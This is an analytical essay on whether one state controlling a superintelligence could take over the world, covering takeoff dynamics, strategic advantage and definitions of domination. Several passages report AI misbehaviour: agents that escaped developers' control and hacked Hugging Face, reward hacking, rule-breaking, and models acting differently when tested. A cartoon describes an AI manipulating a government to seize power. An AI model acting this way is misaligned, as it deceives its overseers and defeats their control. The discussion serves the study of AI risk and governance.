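# Whether a state that alone controlled a superintelligence could take over the world

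## The claim and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and strategists have discussed for about twenty years whether the builder of the first one could dominate everybody else. The most common version of the claim today is that the first state to build and control a superintelligence could take over the world.

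The idea has reached governments. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

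Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the claim about as strongly as anyone has in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and could do decades of military research in a few years. States that have it, he wrote, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, and that a lead of only months might be enough if AI progress sped up sharply. He included nuclear-armed rivals among the states that would lose. In its strongest form, then, the claim is that the first state to control a superintelligence, even if only months ahead, could overpower every other state with little loss to itself and then remain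 dominant indefinitely.

### The chain of steps

That sentence packs in at least seven separate claims.

1. One state gets superintelligence before any other.
2. That state keeps control of the system.
3. Its lead lasts long enough to exploit.
4. The lead becomes economic or military superiority.
5. The state uses that superiority against the others.
6. The result is lasting rule, and not just a won war or a dominant decade.
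7. The state itself holds the power, and not some person or group inside it.

Any of these steps can fail. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming all the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain about 21%. At 95% a step, the figure is about 70%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the arithmetic only shows how quickly the overall probability falls as steps are added. It doesn't show that the claim is improbable, because one cause can make several steps more likely. For example, a big enough jump in AI capability would make both steps 3 and 4 much more likely.

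The outcome also depends on which step fails. If step 3 fails, several states end up with superintelligence and rival powers remain. If step 2 fails, the superintelligence may end up in charge. If only step 7 fails, someone still takes over the world, but it would be inaccurate to call them "the state".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine" and describes it in three stages. First, automated AI research gives the leader a lead that nobody can close. The leader then uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences. Finally, it uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent. These stages match steps 3 to 6. The paper treats step 2 as the doctrine's central belief, and it touches on step 7 when it remarks that the winning state might not stay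 stable internally. It also notes that some proponents don't envisage a disabling strike, but hope that a coalition of democracies will get ahead and then use diplomacy to press everyone else into a nonproliferation agreement.

### What the terms mean

Step 3 depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the AI research. An equation that modellers commonly use, dA/dt = k·A^r, shows why. Ord (2026) starts from it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and a rival who follows the same curve three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability.

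If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and capability approaches infinity at a finite date. If r is 2, a leader twelve months from that date has 1.25 times the capability of a rival three months behind. When the leader is one month from that date, it has four times the rival's capability, though the rival is still only three months behind. This is how a lead of "mere months" could come to matter.

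Ord doesn't expect any real system to follow such a curve all the way up. He also argues that this kind of growth is harder to get than recent models suggest, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time (the "generation time"), and such growth requires that time to shrink rapidly towards zero. A measures AI capability. Step 4 addresses the separate question of how much military or economic power four times as much A would provide.

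A superintelligence is controlled if it reliably follows the directions of an identifiable person, body or rulebook. The controller is whoever can direct it in practice, regardless of who has legal authority over it. If a president has legal command of the system but it obeys an engineer who holds the right credentials, the engineer is the controller.

A monopoly is a period in which one controller has superintelligence and no rival has anything close to it. The first state to get superintelligence may have a monopoly only briefly. If it succeeds in March and a rival succeeds in May, its monopoly lasts two months at most, and less if the rival's systems were nearly as good before May.

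The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group (KatjaGrace, 2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from using it, which is why steps 4 and 5 are separate.

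The obstacle to taking over a nuclear power is its second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Mutually assured destruction depends on this ability, because a state gains nothing by striking first if the victim can still do it unacceptable damage. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale gives three conditions for this deterrence to work. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must matter to the attacker. To have a decisive advantage, a state must be able to prevent at least one of these conditions from being met. Destroying all the missiles and submarines would be enough, as would killing the leaders or building a missile defence that works.

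A singleton is the natural endpoint of step 6. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term covers more than conquest, since a democratic world republic would count as well as a dictatorship. Bostrom also allowed for singletons whose inhabitants almost never notice them. Other writers set a different threshold for "taking over".

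### How the claim developed

The argument did not originally involve states. The mathematician Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make.

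Good attached a condition to that last sentence, and everything here depends on it. As Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes him, the sentence holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave this condition out, as organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. The same collection includes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, so one of the field's early forecasts was wrong about the date.

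According to pimpale, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s and influenced Bostrom, who added the politics. In the 2005 essay, Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton might then be stable forever. He thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form. He also raised the doubt behind step 7, since the outcomes he wanted humanity to avoid included one in which a single state, "or elite group, or an individual", gets superintelligence and uses it to harm or plunder the rest.

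Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future. In Katja Grace's summary, the answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one, and a faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) widens that lead. Bostrom also distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, since a national programme with thousands of staff could be controlled by a handful of people.

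In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner then applied the claim to the United States and China. He argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, that China could still compete by outbuilding America and stealing its algorithms, and that a dictator with superintelligence could remove nearly every threat that dictators have historically faced. He wanted a coalition of democracies to get there first and then use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

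In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise wrote that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were ...". They distinguished "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and lets one state decide its rivals' fate. Their monopoly is on power, which sole possession of the technology might or might not bring. The route they described is an "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research. If 10,000 copies of an AI with the ability of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would still fit into a year. But their policy advice was nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. They argued that states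 should not try for a monopoly, because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

### AI in late 2026, and the assumption of control

As of October 2026 there is no superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues call it "only a theoretical possibility", though they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. But AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. Ord's examples include finding better training algorithms, writing the code for new systems and running experiments on them. He calls these examples minor, and they automate only part of the process. Rendall and colleagues go further, writing that AI coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering and that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible. Developers have also failed to keep their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) within bounds. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging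 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident published in August 2026 by OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

The agents that OpenAI lost control of were much weaker than the superintelligence a state would have to control, which, if anything, makes the episode more worrying for step 2.

Better engineering may fix some of this, but the way developers train these systems creates a deeper difficulty, which Rendall and colleagues describe in two parts. First, training rewards a system for proxies of what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as part of their evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules to get it. Second, reward shapes what a system does without revealing why. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour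 in training but could lead to different behaviour afterwards. Testing is of limited help because the best current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Rendall and colleagues don't conclude that disaster is certain, and they say that experts disagree about how likely misaligned superintelligence is. Hendrycks and colleagues are more definite about the fastest route, a full-throttle recursion. If people start one with today's safeguards, they write, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

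So the question assumes control, which is not a description of current systems or a forecast about later ones. The assumption is reasonable, because without it steps 4 to 7 have no state in them to examine. Amadori and colleagues show how much depends on it. People who expect one state to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they disagree about whether its makers can keep control of it.

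The assumption also complicates the other steps. Faster AI progress would widen the leader's gap and make step 3 more likely, but Ord warns that the same feedback would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to the research that keeps them safe. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the leader might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, and that a two-month lead would leave no time for this. If a state has a six-month lead and spends all of it on control, it may well end up with a superintelligence that obeys it but face a rival that also has one.

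## What would count as taking over the world

"Taking over the world" can mean that a state is able to defeat every other state, that it has defeated them, or that it governs them afterwards. A state that kept both its lead and its control of the superintelligence could still get no further than the first or second. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it didn't use them to conquer the Soviet Union. Many armies have won a war and then failed to hold the country.

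It is debatable whether the United States could have prevailed in 1945. In KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by sending troops across the rest of Europe. Being able to do terrible damage is therefore not enough to win. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* likewise notes that domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, perhaps a position that no present or future attack could overturn.

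A state could also win a war without being able to rule the territory it took. In *What do you imagine, when you imagine “taking over the world”?*, an online discussion, a former infantry soldier recalled conquerors who seized territory and had to hurry back two years later when it rebelled. Another participant said that Napoleon at his height had the final say over an empire, but if he made his brother a king and the brother insisted on a bad decision, Napoleon might not have been able to stop him. The same participant contrasted this with total control, by means such as mind control and near-total surveillance. In ordinary speech, either Napoleon's kind of authority or total control would count as ruling the world if it extended to the whole planet.

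The longest answer in that discussion tried to define the strongest and weakest forms of taking over the world. In the strongest, someone can veto any deliberate action by anybody and take any action open to anybody, and loses no power by doing so. In the weakest, they have enough self-sustaining power to go on controlling global features of the world. Someone who spends a vast fortune to get one law passed in every country, and is then broke, has changed the world but doesn't meet this definition, because their power didn't sustain itself.

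### Where strategists draw the line

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers only ability, and pimpale thinks this leaves too much out. Under the revised test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it could, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing to develop its own, and if it might plausibly have the political will to do so. The test focuses on technology because a state that permanently freezes its rivals' progress and keeps advancing will eventually dominate them, even if the gap is small at the start. If the leader and its rivals start level and the leader improves by 10% a year while the rivals stand still, it will be about 11 times as capable as they are after 25 years and about 117 times as capable after 50.

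The political will matters because a weapon is useless to an owner who is unwilling to use it. pimpale's example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a few people with immunity. A terrorist group might consider that acceptable, so the weapon could give it a decisive advantage, but it would hardly count as one for a democracy, which would never release it.

The point about the bioweapon is fair, but including the will to act in the definition has a drawback. An election could create or destroy a decisive advantage overnight even if the machines stayed the same, and a nervous rival would plan around what the leading state could do, whoever had won. It seems better to treat ability and will separately, since the evidence for each is so different.

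pimpale also argues that a state can pass the test without a war. A treaty could set up a single international AI project and punish any country that defected, which would give the decisive advantage to the project's members jointly, though force would usually stand behind the arrangement. Whether a state has to fight also depends on whether its weapon still works once others know about it. If it does, as with nuclear weapons, a threat may be enough. If it doesn't, as with a secret drone swarm that a forewarned opponent could neutralise, the owner gets nothing from the weapon without using it.

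In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence. By this he means that either the Chinese Communist Party has lost power entirely or China is no longer a great power. The party could fall and leave China as strong as before, or it could go on governing a country with little influence abroad. Neither outcome requires an American occupation, and the second might not even require a hostile act, since a country can lose its rank because another country has outgrown it. The standard also covers only one rival, so the United States could disempower China and still face a nuclear-armed Russia.

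Delaney also distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its objectives against any adversary. A state with an overwhelming strategic advantage achieves them with negligible loss to itself. If a state was sure to defeat China but would lose some of its own cities to surviving missiles, its advantage would be decisive but not overwhelming. Delaney also counts economic losses. A confrontation could divert resources from very rapid economic growth at home, and it would end the gains from trade with the loser.

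The strongest form of the takeover claim, in which the leader overpowers everyone with little loss to itself, requires an overwhelming advantage. An argument that the leader would eventually win doesn't establish that it has such an advantage. Delaney's definition also depends on what the state wants. If the state only wants to avoid being invaded, a good enough defence would guarantee success against every adversary, but the state still couldn't rule anyone. The definition is only as strong as Bostrom intended if the state's objectives include domination.

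Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses a more political standard. It argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. According to the note, the project might quickly be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, manoeuvre others into doing what it wants, prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, and take control of the resources of space, among other things. Forethought calls this speculative. A project with these abilities would determine what happened next for the world, and other actors would regain power only if the project chose to return it.

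If a body could govern the world but immediately handed power back, its position would be closer to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage than to government in the everyday sense. It would have made one enormous decision, but it wouldn't have collected taxes or settled border disputes, which are the kinds of things a singleton would effectively control.

International relations theory offers a standard that fits the ordinary meaning better. Scholars in that field call the present system "anarchy", meaning that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Maurizio Tinnirello, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy, with itself at the top. Other states could keep their parliaments and police under a hierarchy, but they couldn't refuse the dominant state when it insisted. It might insist on so little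 that most people never noticed its control, though anyone who started a project it had forbidden would quickly learn that it was in charge.

### Power that nobody uses

All of this treats the use of power as the problem. In republican political theory, a tradition unrelated to the American party, people are unfree if they have a master, even one who never uses his power. The usual example is a slave with a kind owner. The slave may never be hit or even given an order, but he is still unfree because the owner could change his mind at any time and nothing would stop him.

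Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one person has power over another if he can control what the other does, even if he never uses that ability. Bales calls this domination when the power is illegitimate. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but mentions as one plausible factor that the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. A good basketball coach has power over the players, since he decides who trains and who plays, but he doesn't dominate them, because he decides with the team's consent and for its benefit.

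On this view, a state whose superintelligence could overpower everyone would dominate everyone as soon as it had that ability, even before it made any demands. Bales cites Robert Sparrow, who argues that people should want to avoid domination by AI even if the AI never exercises its power. Working in the same tradition, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh treat control of superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues quote their remark that such a system "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Deudney had already applied republican thought to security between states in his book *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi's (2008) review of the same title placed within a revival of classical political theory.

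People who build AI have worried about this too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts a 2017 memo in which OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk against a structure for the organisation that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". They objected to Musk having that option, even though he might never have used it.

The republican standard seems too broad. The United States could overpower Costa Rica, which has no army, whenever it liked. If the ability is enough, then the United States has already taken over Costa Rica, and every great power has taken over all its weak neighbours. So many states already meet this standard that applying it can't show what superintelligence would change.

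Republicans can reply that what matters is whether anything checks the power. An American president who ordered an invasion of Costa Rica would face Congress, the courts, angry allies and rival powers eager to take advantage, and would need soldiers willing to go. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AI, describes constitutions as ways to deter the abuse of power, above all by dividing that power. The historian Polybius thought Rome was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others. World politics has no constitution, but its several centres of power provide some of the same checks. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) adds that the preferences of a state's constituents constrain what it does, but warns that computing could weaken this internal check by reducing the number of people who take part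 in state decisions. A superintelligence that could defeat all other states combined, and needed no soldiers, would remove the external check and much of the internal one.

I think that this reply succeeds, though it turns domination into a matter of degree.

Costa Rica is somewhat dominated today, and a republican can admit that. But it would be new for everybody to be dominated at once, by someone nobody could punish for abusing the power.

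Even so, a state could dominate the world without taking it over. If a state held such power for a week and then gave it up unused, everyone else would have been at its mercy for that week, but it would be odd to say that it had taken over the world. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* does not make this distinction. It argues that the first superintelligence will by default lead to a de facto global dictatorship, even if a democracy builds it, because whoever controls it can defeat any opposition. That ability is enough for domination, but dictatorship also requires giving orders.

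### Who rules when the machine obeys

If a controller gives the orders and the superintelligence carries them out, the controller rules and the superintelligence is an instrument, like an army that never refuses.

A written constitution for the AI may change this less than it appears to. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have ultimate authority over the AI, including where the constitution is unclear or the board wants to change it. The board would then rule, because it could change the constitution whenever its wishes changed.

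A charter would constrain the controller more if the controller couldn't rewrite it. Delaney raises the possibility that the United States could specify that its AI must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard. If the safeguard held, a later president couldn't use the system for conquest. Delaney doubts that the United States would bind itself so strictly.

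The people who draft such a charter keep power over the questions it settles, even after they leave office or die. Bales makes a related point in a footnote about extinction. If humans left a plan for AI systems to carry out in their absence, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. Whoever interprets the charter has power over the questions it leaves open, such as whether sanctions meant to bring down a government count as helping to overthrow it. If a board decides, it has recovered much of the power that the charter took away. If the superintelligence decides, it has some of that power itself.

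The hardest arrangement to classify is one where a human approves every plan but can't tell whether the plans are any good. A participant in the online discussion argued that if AI systems control the information people see, advise on all their decisions and suggest every plan they choose from, the systems would have "practical control over almost all outcomes", even if people didn't acknowledge them as rulers.

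*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) illustrates the problem with a cartoon. A superintelligent yogurt gives the American government instructions for eliminating the national debt within a year, and warns that the global economy will collapse unless the government follows them exactly. The government gets them slightly wrong and the economy collapses. The yogurt then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan, and uses that power to launch itself into space. It had known from the start that the government would slip up, and each decision the human officials made served its aims.

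Carvalho, an Oxford economist, prefers to read the yogurt as the human elite that will gain new forms of power from the AI revolution. Both readings apply to a state with a superintelligence. Ministers who can't assess a plan depend on the machine, and citizens who can't assess it depend on both the machine and the ministers.

Bales's terms help identify when control has become nominal. He distinguishes power over people from "power-to", the capacity to do a wide range of things. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients regain their health. So a more capable AI doesn't necessarily make humans less powerful. Besides domination, Bales says humans could lose power through incapacitation, where they can no longer build decent lives for themselves, or disenfranchisement, where they no longer influence the overall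 course of civilisation.

Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the distinctions also apply when a person controls the AI. If a dictator has an obedient superintelligence, humanity isn't disenfranchised, because Bales counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. But nearly everyone could still be dominated, and many people could be incapacitated. If events would have gone the same way whatever the dictator wanted, then he is disenfranchised too, and his control is only nominal.

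Bales notes that AI systems could also steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping people's preferences and beliefs. He doesn't class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If a superintelligence shaped its controller's preferences in this way, it would carry out all his requests but would also have determined what they were.

Leaders can have real control over a superintelligence even if they don't understand its plans. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique, but the patient chose to have the operation, could have asked another surgeon, and will notice afterwards whether the pain has gone. The head of a state with a superintelligence can also choose goals and look at results, but would struggle to get a second opinion. During a monopoly nobody else has a comparable system to consult, and another copy of the same system may well share its faults. A monopoly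 therefore strengthens a state abroad while making it harder for its leaders to check the system's advice.

The number of decisions makes this worse. One commenter in the online discussion said the main bottleneck in running the world is how much information the ruler can process. A ruler who spent one minute on each decision, ten hours a day, could review 600 a day. If his system made a million important decisions a day, he would see 0.06% of them.

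If the state controls the superintelligence, its ruler decides whatever his instructions cover, but they may cover very little. A ruler who says only "keep the country safe and prosperous" leaves almost every question about the future of the world to the machine, which could decide all of them without disobeying him.

### Five cases

The table applies the standards to five outcomes. In each case, one state alone controls superintelligence and has brought about only the outcome described.

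| Outcome | Able to dominate everyone? | Able and willing to halt all stronger technology? | Main rival near-totally disempowered? | Hierarchy among states? | Domination on the republican view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI programmes halted, governments left alone | Perhaps not yet, but probably in time | Yes, if the halt lasts and extends beyond AI | Not at first | Yes, on this subject | Yes, unless the others share control of the halt |
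| Over 99% of world output owned, without threats | Unclear | Not on this evidence | Probably, as a great power | No | Yes, if the owner can cut others off at will |
| All other nuclear powers disarmed | Probably | Only if it can also stop rearmament and new weapons | Perhaps | Only if it goes on enforcing the result | Yes, if nothing else checks the victor |
| All territory ruled directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the ruled have a real say |
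| A worldwide standing order that nobody can amend | The system may be, but no person is | Depends on the order, and no actor can change course | Depends on the order | Yes, with the order at the top | Hard to say |

A sensible threshold for takeover lies between domination and direct rule. A state has taken over the world if it actually sets limits that every other state must obey on matters central to their security, and can keep doing so with or without their consent.

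A state that halted every rival AI programme would count as having taken over the world, even though the change might look modest from outside. Other governments would still tax their citizens and command their armies, and a nuclear-armed one could still threaten war. But they would have lost any chance of catching up and would fall further behind every year. The halt would not count as a takeover if a treaty gave those governments a real vote on it, because no single state would then be setting the limits.

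Owning more than 99% of world output does not by itself count as taking over the world. A country could reach that share without making anyone else poorer. If it started with a quarter of world output and everyone else's output stayed the same, its own output would have to grow about 300-fold. (Whether any country could grow that much is a separate question.) Other countries would keep their incomes but have very little say in where civilisation went. Bales describes a similar situation on a larger scale, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment.

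Ownership can also be fragile. In Katja Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. A state, unlike a firm, has an army to protect its property, but its control would then depend on the army rather than on owning the 99%.

A state that disarmed every other nuclear power could keep them disarmed only by establishing a hierarchy over them. If it destroyed their weapons and withdrew, they could start rebuilding the next day. To prevent that, it would have to inspect their factories and laboratories for as long as they knew how to make a bomb, and punish anyone who refused.

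Ruling all territory directly is the clearest case of taking over the world. It is also the least necessary, since the state could get most of what it wanted through governments that obeyed it. A state that directly ruled only some territory would not have taken over the world if an independent rival survived elsewhere.

The standing order is hard to classify by any of these standards. Suppose a state directs its superintelligence to stop anyone, including the state itself, from building weapons of mass destruction, and then destroys its own ability to change the instruction. Afterwards nobody gives orders, so no ruler can change their mind. But nobody can make the order respond to their interests either, which was one of the grounds for calling power illegitimate. Probably the best description is that the drafters took over the world when they fixed the order, and nobody has ruled it since.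 Few people may mind if the order forbids only weapons of mass destruction. But if it also freezes borders and property, everyone born later will live under a settlement they had no part in making and can never change.

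## How a monopoly could arise and whether rivals would let it last

A state could bring about any of these outcomes alone only if it stayed ahead long enough to use its superintelligence. Writers who expect a state to stay ahead that long often multiply the length of its lead by the speed of progress. If AI research runs at ten times its old pace, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. If it runs at a hundred times the old pace, the same lead amounts to fifty years.

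The multiplication works only if the lead stays six months long while progress speeds up, and if everything the state needs speeds up together.

### How months of lead could become years

The forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even without a sudden jump to superintelligence. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that a lead of about thirty years would have been decisive in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and he guessed, while noting that he is no historian, that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world. Because a soft takeoff would be 10 to 100 times faster,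 a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance that some project would get such an advantage at 30% or more.

In one example, he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to run at 60 times that pace for a six-month lead to be worth thirty years.

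No industrial power ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals, because its technology leaked. As Kokotajlo recalls it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. He thought an AI project could keep its technology secret more easily. It is much smaller than an economy, it can run for years on money from investors or a government without selling its discoveries, and it needs to keep its secrets for only a few years.

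Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has and the rival lacks. The other is the time the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI speeds research up tenfold. If both sides keep all their discoveries secret and follow the same path, the rival stays six months behind, but the leader now makes five years of progress at the old pace in that time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If instead nearly all progress comes from published research that both sides can use, the leader's unpublished ideas may still amount to only half a year of progress at the old pace. A rival working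 ten times faster than that would catch up on them in about 18 days.

A lead is much more likely to last if the leader does a large share of the world's research itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo thought that a company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. A state is better placed to keep a lead than a company because it can merge its developers and classify their work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a company could pull so far ahead, but agreed that a major world power might eventually be able to "win a war handily".

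### What might not speed up

Much of what a state must do to turn research into power takes time that faster research doesn't shorten. Imagine a drone that takes one year to design and three years to put into mass production. If AI makes the design ten times faster but leaves the factory schedule unchanged, the drone is ready after 3.1 years instead of four. The whole process is only about 1.3 times faster, so a six-month lead equals less than eight months of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from sceptics, that even the most brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A superintelligence might design a better factory too, but building it would still take time.

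AI research has slow steps of its own. Developers have to train a model before it can help build the next one, and better chip designs are no use until a plant has made the chips. Ord notes that each cycle of AI helping to build better AI may take months or years, and thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could cut that time to near zero. He uses a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why this matters. Suppose the AIs doing the research run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The speed would become infinite after four years, but it stays finite if every doubling takes at least three months.

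A minimum time per generation doesn't protect a rival, though. Suppose every generation of AI takes exactly three months, and its capability equals its predecessor's capability plus the square of that capability, a rule Ord uses as an example. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A rival six months behind is always two generations behind. When the leader is at 6, the rival is at 1. Six months later, the leader is at 1,806 and the rival is at 6. Capability stays finite and the lead is still six months, but the leader has gone from 6 times as capable as the rival to 301 times.

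The example works only if each generation makes a bigger leap than the last. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons to doubt that this could continue for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He also cites Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

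Thorstad also warns against assuming that steep growth will continue. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026.

Although ideas get harder to find, AI would also supply more researchers to look for them. Ord shows how the balance between these effects sets r in the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r. Assume that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the amount of research the AI gets out of each chip. Then r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1, which happens whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, which doesn't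 rule out an intelligence explosion.

His chip figures even suggest that β was well below λ in that industry. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 made chips about three million times as capable, while the research effort needed to sustain the doubling rose about eighteen-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of their work. This rough calculation ignores the factories and capital that each generation of chips also required, and progress in AI software could run into diminishing returns sooner.

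Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will be sustained until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied. His case is weaker against a much shorter burst of growth, which may be all a state needs to stay ahead of one rival. The state would still have to reach superintelligence, but it might then need to be only a few generations ahead.

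### Today's leads, and how rivals could close them

It is hard to say how far ahead the leading developers are. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A gap in test scores also doesn't show how long a rival would take to close it. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a gap of about a year between the best and second-best project was normal for technology, especially for the rare projects with massive funding. If technology advanced at ten times the old pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace, which is well short of his thirty-year yardstick.

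Only a few states could compete. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a contest between just two, on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. China has fewer chips than the United States, though Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to develop superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, the United States could get a monopoly partly because its main rival was working on something else.

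A rival can get a strong model without doing all the research itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If the best published model is four months behind the best private one, any state with enough chips is at most about four months behind too. A state that wanted a monopoly would have to stop its own companies from publishing their best models and hope that no foreign company published anything nearly as good.

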